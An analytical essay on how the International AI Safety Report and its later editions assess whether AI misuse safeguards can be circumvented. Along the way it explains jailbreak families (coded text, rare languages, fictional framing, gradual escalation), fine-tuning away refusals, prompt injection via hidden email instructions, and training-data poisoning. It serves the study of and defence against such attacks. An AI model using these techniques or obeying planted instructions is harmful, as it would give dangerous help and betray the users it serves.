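# The International AI Safety Report 2025 on whether misuse safeguards can be circumvented

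## The report and the terms it uses

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews the scientific research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage those risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the UK government published it on 29 January 2025. The report concludes that people can still get past the safeguards on leading AI models with low to moderate effort. Its conclusions about how much harm follows are much less certain, because the evidence that AI helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks was mixed.

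The report covers only "general-purpose" AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind.

### Who commissioned it, who wrote it and who answers for it

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, a meeting of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the last day of the summit, records that the 29 countries present, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support an international report on the science. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, and provided a secretariat within its AI Safety Institute.

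Ninety-six experts contributed to the full report. A writing group, mostly from universities and research institutes, produced the text. The senior advisers who guided them included people who disagree in public about how dangerous AI is, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that does economic research) each nominated one member of the Expert Advisory Panel.

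Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the panel advised the Chair, who had the last word on the scope, the choice of writers and the final wording. The panel had to meet at least twice and comment on drafts, and a member who still disagreed could ask for a footnote or an appendix. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version, has a section headed "Differing views", but the full report's table of contents does not list one.

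According to the disclaimer at the front, the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, but the report does not represent his views or those of any other contributor or supporting government. These statements are consistent if the report is read as the Chair's best account of what the literature supports. Thirty governments nominated people to comment on the report, but the governments did not negotiate or sign its text.

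AI companies also read drafts. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and the civil society reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND. So some of the firms whose safeguards the writers were judging could comment on the drafts. UK government officials wrote on the web page that accompanied publication, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content, and that the writers considered all feedback and used it where needed. The UK government ran the secretariat, so it is not a neutral source on this point. But the published report includes a finding that is unflattering to the companies, which is some evidence that they had no veto.

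### What the writers counted as evidence

The International AI Safety Report 2025 contains no experiments of its own, because the Bletchley statement had ruled out "producing new material". Every claim it makes about safeguards rests on tests that other people ran on whichever models they could access.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. Its references to the most advanced AI mean models such as GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old.

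Bengio and the other writers also accepted work that had not gone through peer review, the check by independent specialists that academic journals require, citing the speed of the field. They instead listed signs of a good source: it makes an original contribution, deals fairly with earlier work and with objections, describes its methods, admits their limits, and has influenced other scientists. These are matters of judgment, so a reader can't easily check how strictly the writers applied them.

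An asterisk in the reference list marks any report that a for-profit AI company published, and any preprint (a paper posted online before review) with at least half its authors at such companies. In the chapter on risk management, the writers cite 16 works, three of which carry an asterisk, for the claim that users can get around safeguards through prompts. They cite 18 works, none with an asterisk, for the claim that simple changes to a model can also get around safeguards. The evidence for these two claims therefore comes mainly from researchers outside the companies.

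The government's principles required the writers to state where experts agree and to explain where they don't, and in many places the writers offered no confident view. This is why the text has so many hedges, words such as "often" or "generally" that limit how much a sentence claims. The writers were also not allowed to recommend policy. They could describe the "evidence dilemma", their term for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late, but they could not tell governments which to choose. The UK government said the principles took inspiration from bodies such as the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate science.

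Bengio added a note at the front about two new models that appeared between the cut-off and publication. OpenAI had shared early test results for o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, including a reasoning test that Bengio had thought out of reach until recently. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which he took as a sign that the cost of running such models was coming down. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. The note has no new evidence on whether safeguards can be circumvented, but a more capable model could be more useful to someone who does get past them.

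### The editions

The January 2025 report belongs to a series:

- May 2024: the interim report, with 75 experts, for a summit in Seoul.
- 29 January 2025: the first full report, for a summit in Paris the following month.
- 15 October 2025: the First Key Update, on capabilities and what they mean for risk. The date is from the Australian government's *First key update* (2025).
- 25 November 2025: the second update, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management. This date is from the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).
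- 3 February 2026: the second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), for a summit in India.

The two updates were not part of the original plan. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but kept misuse and safeguards. Over 100 experts took part. The United States, which had sent a Department of Commerce official to the 2025 panel, is no longer on the list of countries that nominated panel members.

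The February 2026 edition seems to be the latest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, still cites it, with an access date of 21 October. A United Nations panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That report is easy to confuse with the February edition, but the panel is a separate body and its report is not part of the series.

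### The terms, with one example

Imagine that a chain of hardware shops puts a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about paint, drills and door locks. One evening a visitor asks it how to open his neighbour's front door without the key. He wants to steal something, so this is misuse: the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. (The report's term is "malicious use".)

The assistant runs on a model that the chain rents from an AI company. A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces an output. Its output depends on its weights, a huge set of numbers adjusted during training. The whole assistant, including its chat window, product database and any filters, is a system. The International AI Safety Report 2025 makes the same distinction, describing the ChatGPT app as a system and GPT-4 as the model it runs on.

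A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model or a system from helping with harmful acts. The AI company may have trained the model to refuse questions about burglary. The chain may have added a filter that blocks messages about break-ins, and it may ban people who keep sending them. The filter and the ban are system-level safeguards because they sit around the model and leave it unchanged. Defence in depth means using several layers like this because no single one is reliable. The report uses both "safeguard" and "guardrails", but its glossary defines only "guardrails", as "built-in safety constraints". Readers therefore have to work out from the context whether a sentence is about the model's training or the filters around it.

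A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse because of its training. For example, an assistant might refuse to explain how to open a lock, but then explain it when the user says he is a novelist whose hero is a burglar. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests without being changed. The novelist story would be one if it also worked for hot-wiring cars and forging cheques.

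People can also get around safeguards by changing the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. The chain might fine-tune its assistant on product manuals. AI companies use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse, and someone with the right access can use it to train the refusals away.

That access is easiest to get with an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. If the chain's assistant ran on Llama, the visitor could ignore the website and run the same model on his own computer, where the chain's filter and bans wouldn't apply. The developer has no practical way to recall a copy once he has it.

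Before launch, the chain could pay people to spend a week trying to talk the assistant into helping a burglar. This is red-teaming, an organised attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The developer can then use adversarial training, which means training the model on the attacks that worked so that it resists similar ones.

A successful jailbreak does not necessarily make the visitor more dangerous. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with AI than without it, and marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. There are plenty of lock-picking videos online, and if they are as good as the assistant, the jailbreak adds very little to what the visitor could already do.

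### Safe, robust and adversarially robust

In the section on training more trustworthy models, Bengio and the other writers distinguish three properties that people often confuse. A system's behaviour is safe if it avoids harmful mistakes, such as giving users dangerous information. The system is robust if it behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, and adversarially robust if it does so even when someone is trying to make it misbehave.

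The shop assistant is safe, in this sense, if it refuses the plain question about the neighbour's door. It is robust if it also refuses when the question contains spelling mistakes, or when a customer asks in Swahili because they happen to speak it. It is adversarially robust if it still refuses when someone has noticed that it is weaker in Swahili and switches to Swahili for that reason. The two Swahili messages could be identical, but the second person is searching for an input on which the assistant fails.

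This makes adversarial robustness much harder to achieve. A developer can't test every possible prompt, and an attacker needs only one that works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. So a persistent user can still get a harmful response in an afternoon from a model that refuses 99 out of 100 harmful requests. A high refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests therefore does not contradict the finding about "low to moderate effort", which concerns this third property.

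## What the report says about circumvention, and how firmly

The International AI Safety Report 2025 states its finding about circumvention at least five times, more strongly in some places than in others. According to the executive summary of the January 2025 edition, which is the version most readers will see, adversaries can find new ways to "circumvent these safeguards with low to moderate effort".

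The sentence before "these safeguards" is about adversarial training, so the report is claiming only that people can get past a model's training to refuse. The claim doesn't cover the filters and monitoring around a model, which the report discusses in the next bullet point.

### The versions of the claim

Bengio and colleagues make their strongest claim that safeguards can be circumvented in section 3.2.1, which lists technical reasons why the risks of AI are hard to manage. They write that users have "consistently" been able to get past the safeguards of state-of-the-art models "with relative ease". This claim is also broader than the one in the executive summary, because it includes simple changes to the model as well as prompting.

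The wording varies within a few pages in section 3.4.1, on training safer models. The summary box at the top repeats the phrase "low to moderate effort". Further down, the report says that attackers need "only moderate effort", and later that it is "generally easy" to find new jailbreaks for the best models. Section 3.4.2, on monitoring and filters, says that "moderately skilled users can often circumvent these safeguards".

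These phrases mean much the same thing about whether the safeguards can be circumvented, but they differ more on who could do it. If circumvention takes low effort, nearly anyone with a few hours and a motive to do harm could manage it. If it takes moderate effort or skill, some of those people would give up. "Low to moderate" covers both cases, so a government can't tell from it which one to plan for.

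The International AI Safety Report 2025 also states more broadly that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". "Reliably" makes this a statement about what developers can guarantee, and it gives no failure rate. According to section 3.2.1, computer scientists can't yet promise that "System X will not do Y". But "overtly" makes the statement harsher, because it means the failures include answers anyone would recognise as harmful, such as instructions for committing crimes.

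Section 3.2.1 also contains a weaker claim, that developers "have not always been able to prevent" well-known harmful behaviour. This would be true even if they prevented it most of the time.

### No scale for effort, skill or frequency

The International AI Safety Report 2025 doesn't define "moderate effort" or "moderately skilled". Effort could mean hours of work, money, the number of failed attempts or the training someone needs beforehand, and a method that requires a lot of one may require little of another.

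Two cases in section 3.2.1 show how much the phrase might have to cover. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on just ten harmful examples undid its safeguards. Users found ways around the safety training of o1, a newer OpenAI model, within days of its release, and researchers publicised a reliable method three weeks after the release. The report doesn't give the hours of work behind that method, which could have been one or several hundred.

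How hard it is to circumvent a safeguard also depends on who is doing it. Discovering a jailbreak may take skill and patience, but once someone posts it online, anyone can copy and paste it until the developer notices. Phrases such as "find new ways" describe the person who discovers the attack, while "with relative ease" could also describe the people who copy it. This may partly explain why the wording varies, but the report doesn't draw the distinction.

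The International AI Safety Report 2025 attaches no numbers to "often", "generally" or "usually", so one reader could take "often" to mean a fifth of attempts and another four fifths. The IPCC, whose procedures partly inspired the report's, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 gives no probability that safeguards can be circumvented, which is understandable. The report notes that nobody has a workable way to quantify the risk of unexpected failures in large AI systems. The success of an attack also depends on the attacker, the model and how long the attacker keeps trying, so a single probability would mean very little. But the IPCC's confidence scale doesn't need probabilities and would have suited this subject well. It runs from very low to very high and reflects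 how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The report could have expressed high confidence that people can find jailbreaks for leading models, and low confidence about how much harm the jailbreaks cause.

### Passages that conflict

According to the summary box in section 3.4.1, a better understanding of what happens inside models has helped both attackers and defenders "without a clear winner". In the text below the box, Bengio and the other writers discuss the same research and conclude that "the advantage remains with attackers".

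The two phrases can be reconciled. "Without a clear winner" could describe the change since May 2024, with both sides improving about equally, and the other phrase could describe who was ahead at the end. If attackers led at the start and both sides improved equally, attackers still lead. But the report doesn't explain this, and somebody who reads only the box will think the contest is a draw. The report also says the lead could shrink for some models. If future attacks depend on seeing a model's internal workings, outsiders will struggle to mount them against a model whose weights the company keeps private.

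The summary box in Section 3.4.2 contains the claim that moderately skilled users can often get past monitoring tools. But the section also lists "how easy they are to circumvent" among the main gaps in the evidence on these tools, and adds that scientists lack a thorough quantitative understanding of how well the tools work in real settings. Given these gaps, it's hard to see how the writers know that moderate skill is often enough.

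The body of that section contains no study of how skilled the successful users were. Its clearest evidence of easy evasion is about watermarks, hidden marks in AI-generated images, audio or text that people can remove with simple edits. The executive summary makes a single claim about both tools that detect AI-generated content and tools that spot harmful requests. That claim is therefore better supported for watermarks than for the filters meant to stop someone from getting help with a weapon.

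The International AI Safety Report 2025 is also inconsistent about policy. It describes itself as "not in any way prescriptive", but section 3.4.1 calls it "critical" to require live monitoring, rapid response and adversarial training for potentially dangerous systems. A government would normally impose such requirements on a whole industry, so this is effectively a policy recommendation. The report also states that regulation of current systems "will have to focus" on how companies train and develop them.

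The report uses the word "critical" in a sentence that begins by acknowledging that research on these measures is preliminary. The main support for rapid response is a single study, in which a system blocked more than 95% of attacks after seeing one example of the same kind. This result is promising, but it is limited evidence for a requirement.

### The two main hedges

Section 3.4.1 includes a table of jailbreaks, such as asking for bomb-making instructions in Morse code. Bengio and his co-authors concede in the caption that leading systems "now resist most of these methods". They wrote the example answers by hand, so the table illustrates what a successful jailbreak looks like but doesn't record real ones.

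This hedge mostly weakens the claim that circumvention takes little effort, and does little to weaken the claim that attacks exist. The caption also states that the methods worked on systems available when the methods came out, and that people keep finding new ones. Any fixed list of jailbreaks will become outdated as developers train their models against it, so someone who copies an old method from a published table will probably fail, while someone who looks for a new one may well succeed.

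The International AI Safety Report 2025 also hedges about harm. It states that new jailbreaks are generally easy to find, then adds that it is "unclear how widely" people use them to cause harm outside research. This limit is important because most of the evidence on circumvention comes from researchers who attacked models on purpose. Criminals don't usually publish their methods, and AI companies, which can see what people ask their models, often share little of what they know. The lack of evidence could mean that few people use jailbreaks to do harm, or that outsiders wouldn't find out if they did.

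The executive summary states that adversaries can get past safeguards with low to moderate effort. It does not mention that leading models resist most of the known tricks, or that it was unclear how often people use jailbreaks for real crimes.

### Four meanings of "can be circumvented"

People who say that AI safeguards "can be circumvented" may mean at least four different things. Take the visitor to the hardware shop's website, who wants to open his neighbour's front door:

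- **An attack exists.** There is some prompt that gets the assistant to explain how to open the lock.
- **The attack is cheap.** He can find that prompt, or copy it from someone, without much time, money or skill.
- **The attack is reliable.** The prompt works most of the times he tries it.
- **The help is usable.** The instructions are correct, he is able to follow them, and the door opens.

Each of these can be true without the ones below it. He might find a prompt after a month of trying, or find one in a minute that works once in fifty attempts. He might also get a fluent, confident explanation of the wrong kind of lock.

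The International AI Safety Report 2025 states, with almost no hedging, that some attacks circumvent misuse safeguards. The claim needs little hedging because a single working jailbreak proves it for a given model.

The phrases "relative ease" and "low to moderate effort" add the claim that attacks don't take much effort. Without a scale for effort, this claim would be very hard to disprove. If a team of specialists needed three weeks of full-time work to break a new model, one person could call that moderate effort and another could call it a success for the defence.

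The International AI Safety Report 2025 makes a weaker claim about how reliably circumvention works than a quick reading suggests. In section 3.2.1, "consistently" seems to mean that companies keep releasing new models and users keep getting past their safeguards, which doesn't imply that any particular attempt will work. In section 3.4.1, the report says that users can "often" bypass safeguards. This is closer to a claim about success rates, but the report gives no rate. It also says that some jailbreaks make models "much more likely to comply" with harmful requests. The comparison is with asking plainly, so if models almost never comply with plain requests, compliance could still be rare with a jailbreak.

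The report's sentences on circumvention are about getting a model to "comply with harmful requests" or "engage in harmful behaviour". They don't claim that the resulting help is usable, and a model can comply by giving a wrong answer. The report also describes how language models invent facts and citations. It discusses whether AI gives criminals useful help in separate chapters on weapons and cyberattacks, where its claims are much more cautious.

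Researchers study safeguards and capabilities in different ways. To measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse, which the International AI Safety Report 2025 notes that companies sometimes provide. Researchers test safeguards by attacking the ordinary version. Neither test necessarily shows how good a jailbroken model's answers are. A jailbreak might make them worse, because a model that has to reply in Morse code may make mistakes it wouldn't make in plain English. Anyone who infers from the two tests that a jailbroken model could help build a weapon is therefore assuming that the model can still use its knowledge after the jailbreak.

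### How the wording changed between editions

The phrase "low to moderate effort" appeared in two editions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does not use it in its executive summary or its section on safeguards. The table gives the headline wording of each edition that dealt with the subject.

| Edition | Who gets past the safeguards | How easily |
|---|---|---|
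| Bengio, interim report, May 2024 | "adversaries" | "can typically find alternative inputs", with "low to moderate effort" |
| Bengio, first full report, January 2025 | "adversaries" | "can still find new ways", with "low to moderate effort" |
| Bengio, second update, November 2025 | "sophisticated attackers" | about half of the time when they have ten attempts |
| Bengio and colleagues, second full report, February 2026 | "users" | "can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs" |

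The wording on circumvention became stronger between the interim report of May 2024 and the full report of January 2025. The interim report describes adversaries finding inputs that "reduce the effectiveness of safeguards", while in the full report adversaries "circumvent" them. An input that lowers a model's refusal rate from 99% to 80% reduces a safeguard's effectiveness, but someone who has circumvented the safeguard has the answer they wanted. The full report also drops the word "typically", which had roughly indicated how often adversaries succeed.

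The interim report already used the phrase "with relative ease" and cited two works for it. Eight months later, the January report made a somewhat stronger claim, adding "consistently" and extending the sentence to cover simple changes to the model, and it cited 34 works. It was also more open about the claim's limits, adding the two main hedges, neither of which is in the interim report's section on robustness.

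The November update dropped the phrases "low to moderate effort" and "moderately skilled users". It says instead that "sophisticated attackers" "routinely" find ways past safeguards. This could mean that circumvention had come to require expertise, or "sophisticated" may simply describe the people who took part in the cited tests. The update does not claim that ordinary users now fail. The bigger change is that the headline now includes a success rate, its first checkable claim about reliability.

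However, the same update says "some evidence suggests" that getting past safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. The evidence it gives is weak. Its main example is a study in which 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to make it misbehave when it received certain prompts. That is an attack on the training data, which is quite different from prompting a finished model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The other example is a finding about side effects, that models fine-tuned for one harmful purpose also behave badly in unrelated situations. As described there, neither line of research compares the cost of attack with the cost of defence over time.

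The update is also less definite than the January finding that no method reliably prevents unsafe outputs. It concludes that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain" and that there is significant disagreement about whether they are sufficient.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote the mildest summary of the series, saying that attacks "have become more difficult" and that users can "sometimes" get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. They are harsher in the section on safeguards, where they write that AI systems "remain persistently vulnerable" and attackers "still succeed at a high rate". These descriptions could both be true if the success rate has fallen but is still high, though "sometimes" is a strange word for a high rate. The summary is milder than the chapter this time, whereas the January 2025 summary was harsher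 than its chapter because it left out the hedges.

The two hedges also changed. The January 2025 report says that leading systems in general resisted most of the jailbreaks in its table. The February 2026 report says this only of "many" leading models, which is slightly less reassuring. Its section on safeguards also no longer says that it is unclear how widely people use jailbreaks to cause harm. Instead, the caption of the new table begins by naming "malicious actors" among those who have used jailbreaks, whereas the old caption named nobody. This is a stronger claim about real misuse, although the report gives no figure there for how often it happens.

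Some of these changes may reflect different writers' choice of adjectives rather than new evidence. Sören Mindermann was the scientific lead and Daniel Privitera the lead writer for the first two editions in the table, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers for the last two. But the finding that attacks succeed less often is based on new results, which AI companies reported for models released up to the summer of 2025, more than half a year after the January edition's cut-off.

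## Getting past safeguards by prompting

Jailbreaks work because a model trained to refuse a question can usually still answer it. Developers first train the model on trillions of words of text, some of which explains how to do harmful things, and then on a much smaller set of examples that show it how to decline harmful requests. The International AI Safety Report 2025 says this second stage involves little human guidance compared with the first, perhaps too little to remove harmful knowledge completely.

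### Why refusal training leaves gaps

The refusal examples cover only some of the harmful requests people might make. A developer can write examples about burglary, poisons and fraud, but the model has to generalise from them to everything else it should refuse. It tends to generalise correctly when a new request resembles the examples. If a request looks very different, the model may understand it, because its first round of training was much broader, but still fail to refuse it.

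Developers can't fix this by testing every input. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible twenty-word messages, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to check, and real prompts can run to thousands of words or include images.

The table of jailbreaks in the January 2025 report lists five families. Two change the form of a request, either by disguising the text, for example as a coded message, or by switching to a language that is rare in the training data. The model can often read the result, but few of its refusal examples looked like that. Two others nest the request inside another task, such as finishing a computer program, or prime the model with made-up examples of an assistant complying. In these cases the request may be readable, but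 the model's training to finish tasks and continue patterns conflicts with its training to refuse. In the fifth, gradual escalation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several messages, so each step is only slightly worse than the last. Attackers can also combine the families.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training tries to fill these gaps with examples of attacks. For the hardware shop's assistant, it would go roughly like this:

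1. People, or an attacking program, look for prompts that get the model to do something it should refuse. Suppose they find that the novelist story works on the question about the neighbour's lock.
2. The developer pairs that prompt with the response the model should have given, such as a polite refusal.
3. Further training adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal more likely. The developer normally mixes in harmless questions about locks and novels, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse those too.
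4. The attackers try again, and whatever works goes back to step 2.

A developer can only train a model against failures that someone has found. After one round of training, the model will refuse the novelist, and probably a screenwriter with the same story, but it may still answer a request in a quite different form. Once the model is public, many more people look for such requests. They can study the finished model, whereas the developer had to guess what they would try. The developer patches the failures they find, and they move on to looking for others. The January 2025 report calls this a game of "cat and mouse" and says that models remained generally vulnerable after adversarial training, especially to attacks that use images.

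Some requests are also harmful only in certain contexts. A locksmith's question about how a lock works is harmless, but the model can't learn from training examples who is asking. If the developer trains it to refuse all such questions, it becomes less useful to people who have legitimate reasons to ask.

### The position in 2024

Users subverted the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release. The January 2025 report contrasted failures like this one with a rapid-response system that blocked over 95% of attacks and with "preliminary progress" on methods that work on a model's internal states.

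Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) developed the 95% defence in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that no model would resist every attack, and asked how quickly a developer could block a new kind of attack after noticing it. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six known jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, covering a range of other harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations, along with ordinary harmless queries, to retrain a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model.

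After the system adapted, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind was 99.6% lower than before, and that of variants the filter had not seen was 93.6% lower. An attack that had worked half the time would now work 0.2% of the time in the first case and 3.2% in the second. The filter refused hardly any more harmless queries than before.

This is a strong result for a filter. The January 2025 report cites it in the section on training models, but Peng and colleagues did not change the model itself, so it is not evidence that training can make a model robust. The method also depends on someone noticing a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, so the first attackers get what they asked for, and any attacker who goes unnoticed can continue. The test was also fairly easy in some ways. All six strategies were already public, programs carried out the attacks, and the models were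 GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. A skilled person who kept probing the new filter might have done better than the prepared variants.

Defences that work on internal states had a weaker record. One of them, representation rerouting, trains a model to redirect the internal activity that would normally produce a harmful answer, so that the answer breaks down. Peng and colleagues wrote that it substantially improved robustness but was publicly broken within hours of its release. They compared this with image recognition, where researchers had worked on a similar problem for a decade and published thousands of papers with little progress. Existing attacks, once properly tuned, often defeated new defences there.

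### How long a jailbreak takes now

The best measurements of the effort needed to get past safeguards come from the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which hosted the report's secretariat. Its red team poses as attackers and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that by December 2025 the team had found one for every system it had tested.

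The time needed to get past safeguards had risen a great deal in some cases. The institute tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later system took over seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

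These figures make "low to moderate effort" somewhat more concrete. Ten minutes with a public attack is low effort. Seven hours of a specialist's time is hard to call low, but it would not deter a determined group that had one.

The UK AI Security Institute also found that its universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. An attacker who finds a good jailbreak therefore seems to lose little of the model's ability. In comparing the two systems, however, the institute measured how often each complied, and it cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

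Seven hours was also close to the best that any developer had achieved, on the topic that developers defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute also found that models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. "Low effort" was therefore still a fair description of getting past safeguards for many kinds of misuse at the end of 2025.

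The institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition, and found little sign that more capable models were more robust. The scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the progress to companies spending money and effort on particular defences, including separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations. The institute attacks whole systems with those classifiers switched on, so its times can't be used to work out how much of the improvement came from better training of the model.

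Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on which expert does the work, what attacks they already know and how lucky they are. Automation makes it rougher still, because an expert with an automated tool may need fewer hours on the next model even if its safeguards are just as good. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

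The institute was still bypassing safeguards in the spring of 2026. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It refused at first, but complied after they used a program to send it thousands of prompts. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT model. This was probably the test described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, in which one universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

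Getting hacking tips took six hours, much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for topics outside biology. Strong safeguards may now cover cyberattacks as well, though the two figures come from different models and attacks. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini.

### What developers reported later in 2026

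Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model, what they found, and what safeguards it has. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the company now uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red for adversarial training. A program can try far more prompts than a human team, which speeds up the search for failures.

The model may learn to resist only that particular attacker. OpenAI tried to check for this by taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It reports high refusal rates and believes its robustness training is the reason.

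OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. Some of this gap may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI explains in the system card that attackers wrote the fixed prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score worse. Someone attacking Astra today would look for prompts that work against it.

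A separate test with adaptive attackers comes closer to this. The attacking program converses with the model and changes its approach in response to the answers. OpenAI gives the attacker several attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training. OpenAI ran all these jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers used in the real product. The scores therefore understate the protection of the whole system and can't be compared with the institute's figures in hours.

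Anthropic made a narrower statement about its model Fable 5.1, saying it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, or severe ones that nobody has found yet. Anthropic also accepted that the model's classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses.

### Where the ten-attempt figure comes from

In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that "sophisticated attackers" get past safeguards with jailbreaks about half of the time when given ten attempts. The update credits the data to Zou and colleagues' *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), as cited by Anthropic, apparently in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

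The data came from a public competition held in March and April 2025 on the security firm Gray Swan's platform. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, trying about 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending an email or buying something. The organisers used 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the best attacks as a benchmark, a standard test they could run on other models.

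Anthropic reports that Gray Swan ran this benchmark on 23 models, and that the ten-attempt score is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works within ten attempts. "Half of the time" therefore means half of the scenarios, and the success rate of a single attempt is much lower.

In the benchmark, the ten attempts are recordings of attacks that had already worked in the competition, although the phrase "sophisticated attackers" suggests a skilled person making ten attempts on a new model. The count of ten leaves out all the failed prompts that people tried before finding those attacks. But a recorded attack can't adapt to the model being tested, as a person could.

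The figure is also only partly about users who jailbreak a model. The update describes prompt injection as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, which could cover any jailbreak. Anthropic uses the term for instructions that an attacker hides in material the model works with, such as a document or web page. In that case the user is often the victim, not someone seeking help with a crime. For example, an assistant might forward the company payroll because someone hid an instruction to do so in an email.

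Zou and colleagues found that direct attacks in the chat succeeded in 5.7% of the competition's sessions and planted instructions in 27.1%. Direct attempts to get prohibited content, such as malicious code or scams, had a success rate of 4.8%. This category is the closest to misuse as the January 2025 report discusses it, but it also included copyrighted text. The ten-attempt figure combines all these attacks, so it is weak evidence about how often a user could get help with a weapon.

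Zou and colleagues tested 19 models on the benchmark, and for most of them ten attempts were enough to break nearly every scenario. The update's figure of "about half" is therefore not typical of the models in the original study either. It presumably describes the more robust models in the update's chart, which also includes later ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

There is also a problem with the chart's downward trend. According to its caption, each point shows a model "shortly after release", starting with models from April 2024. But people wrote the attacks in March and April 2025, so the 2024 models can't have faced them shortly after release. People had also practised on the older models, which gives newer models an advantage unrelated to better safeguards. This advantage may be small, because the attacks also worked well on two models that weren't in the competition, but it could explain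 some of the decline.

More recent results suggest that defenses against planted instructions have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that 0.21% of such attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an automated test, down from 3.77%. But the test used GPT-Red, the same approach OpenAI had used to train the model, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

### From ten attempts to a hundred

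Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, independently of the others. The chance that ten attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. If that chance is 50%, *p* is about 6.7%. Thirty attempts are three lots of ten, so the chance that they all fail is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and an attacker would get through 87.5% of the time. With a hundred attempts, the chance of getting through would be 99.9%.

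But these assumptions are doubtful. Some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If attackers always broke half of them within ten attempts and never broke the other half, the score would be 50% after ten attempts and still 50% after thirty. Many attacks are also variations on one idea, so when one fails, similar ones will probably fail too.

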